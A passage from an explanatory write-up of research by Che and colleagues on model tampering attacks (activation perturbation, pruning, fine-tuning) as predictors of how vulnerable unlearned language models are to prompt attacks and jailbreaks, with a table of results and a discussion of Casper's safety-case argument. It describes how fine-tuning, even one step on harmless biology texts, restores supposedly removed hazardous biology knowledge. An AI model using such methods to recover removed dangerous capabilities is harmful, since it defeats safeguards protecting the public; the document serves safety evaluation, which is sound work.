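| Activation perturbation | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Better of the two biology fine-tunings | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

If these figures are right, no single attack both predicts which models are more vulnerable to prompts and gives a cautious estimate of how vulnerable they are. Pruning is the best predictor, but it recovers far less knowledge than the prompts do. Biology fine-tuning almost always gives a cautious estimate but is practically useless for telling which model is safer. Perturbing activations falls in between, with a correlation of 0.66, which corresponds to about 44% of the variation between models.

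The correlations are also less certain than they would be with 65 independent models. Nearly all of the models are snapshots from eight training runs, so Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

The cautious estimates can be far higher than what tested prompt attacks achieve. Representation rerouting had the best combined score for removing the knowledge and preserving the model's other abilities. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer who used the tampering result to predict the effect of prompts would expect a gain of 40 percentage points, when the best prompt attack gained two. Unknown prompt attacks may do better than the five tested, but there is no particular reason to think they would close most of that gap.

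Fine-tuning on biology texts can't only be teaching the model the material again, because a single training step on 64 *harmless* biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The knowledge was evidently still in the weights, but it is not yet known whether a prompt can elicit it.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering helps someone who already has prompt attacks. They predicted the success of the best prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks, leaving out one removal method at a time. With three attacks as predictors, including tampering raised the share of variation explained from 0.77 to 0.82. The gain is small, but tampering had little room to improve the prediction because the prompt attacks resemble each other, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. A new attack might be less like the known ones, and tampering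 could then add more. Tampering didn't consistently help predict the success of the *average* prompt attack.

The results carried over less well to other tests. The success of tampering on WMDP-Bio correlated only weakly with results on the UK AI Security Institute's separate set of biology questions, except for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text. For jailbreaks, Che and colleagues had only nine models and found no clear correlation between tampering and the standard prompt attacks. Fine-tuning still did better than the best of those attacks on eight of the nine, and the exception was a model deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests.

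Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that resistance to fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case even for closed models, whose users can't change the weights. Passing such a test would be much better evidence of safety than surviving a list of known jailbreaks. But the test is currently so hard that it hardly distinguishes between models. According to Casper, the best defences withstand fine-tuning on dozens of examples at most. In the biology experiments, only one of the eight removal methods held up well against fine-tuning, and the text from the resulting models was often not fluent.
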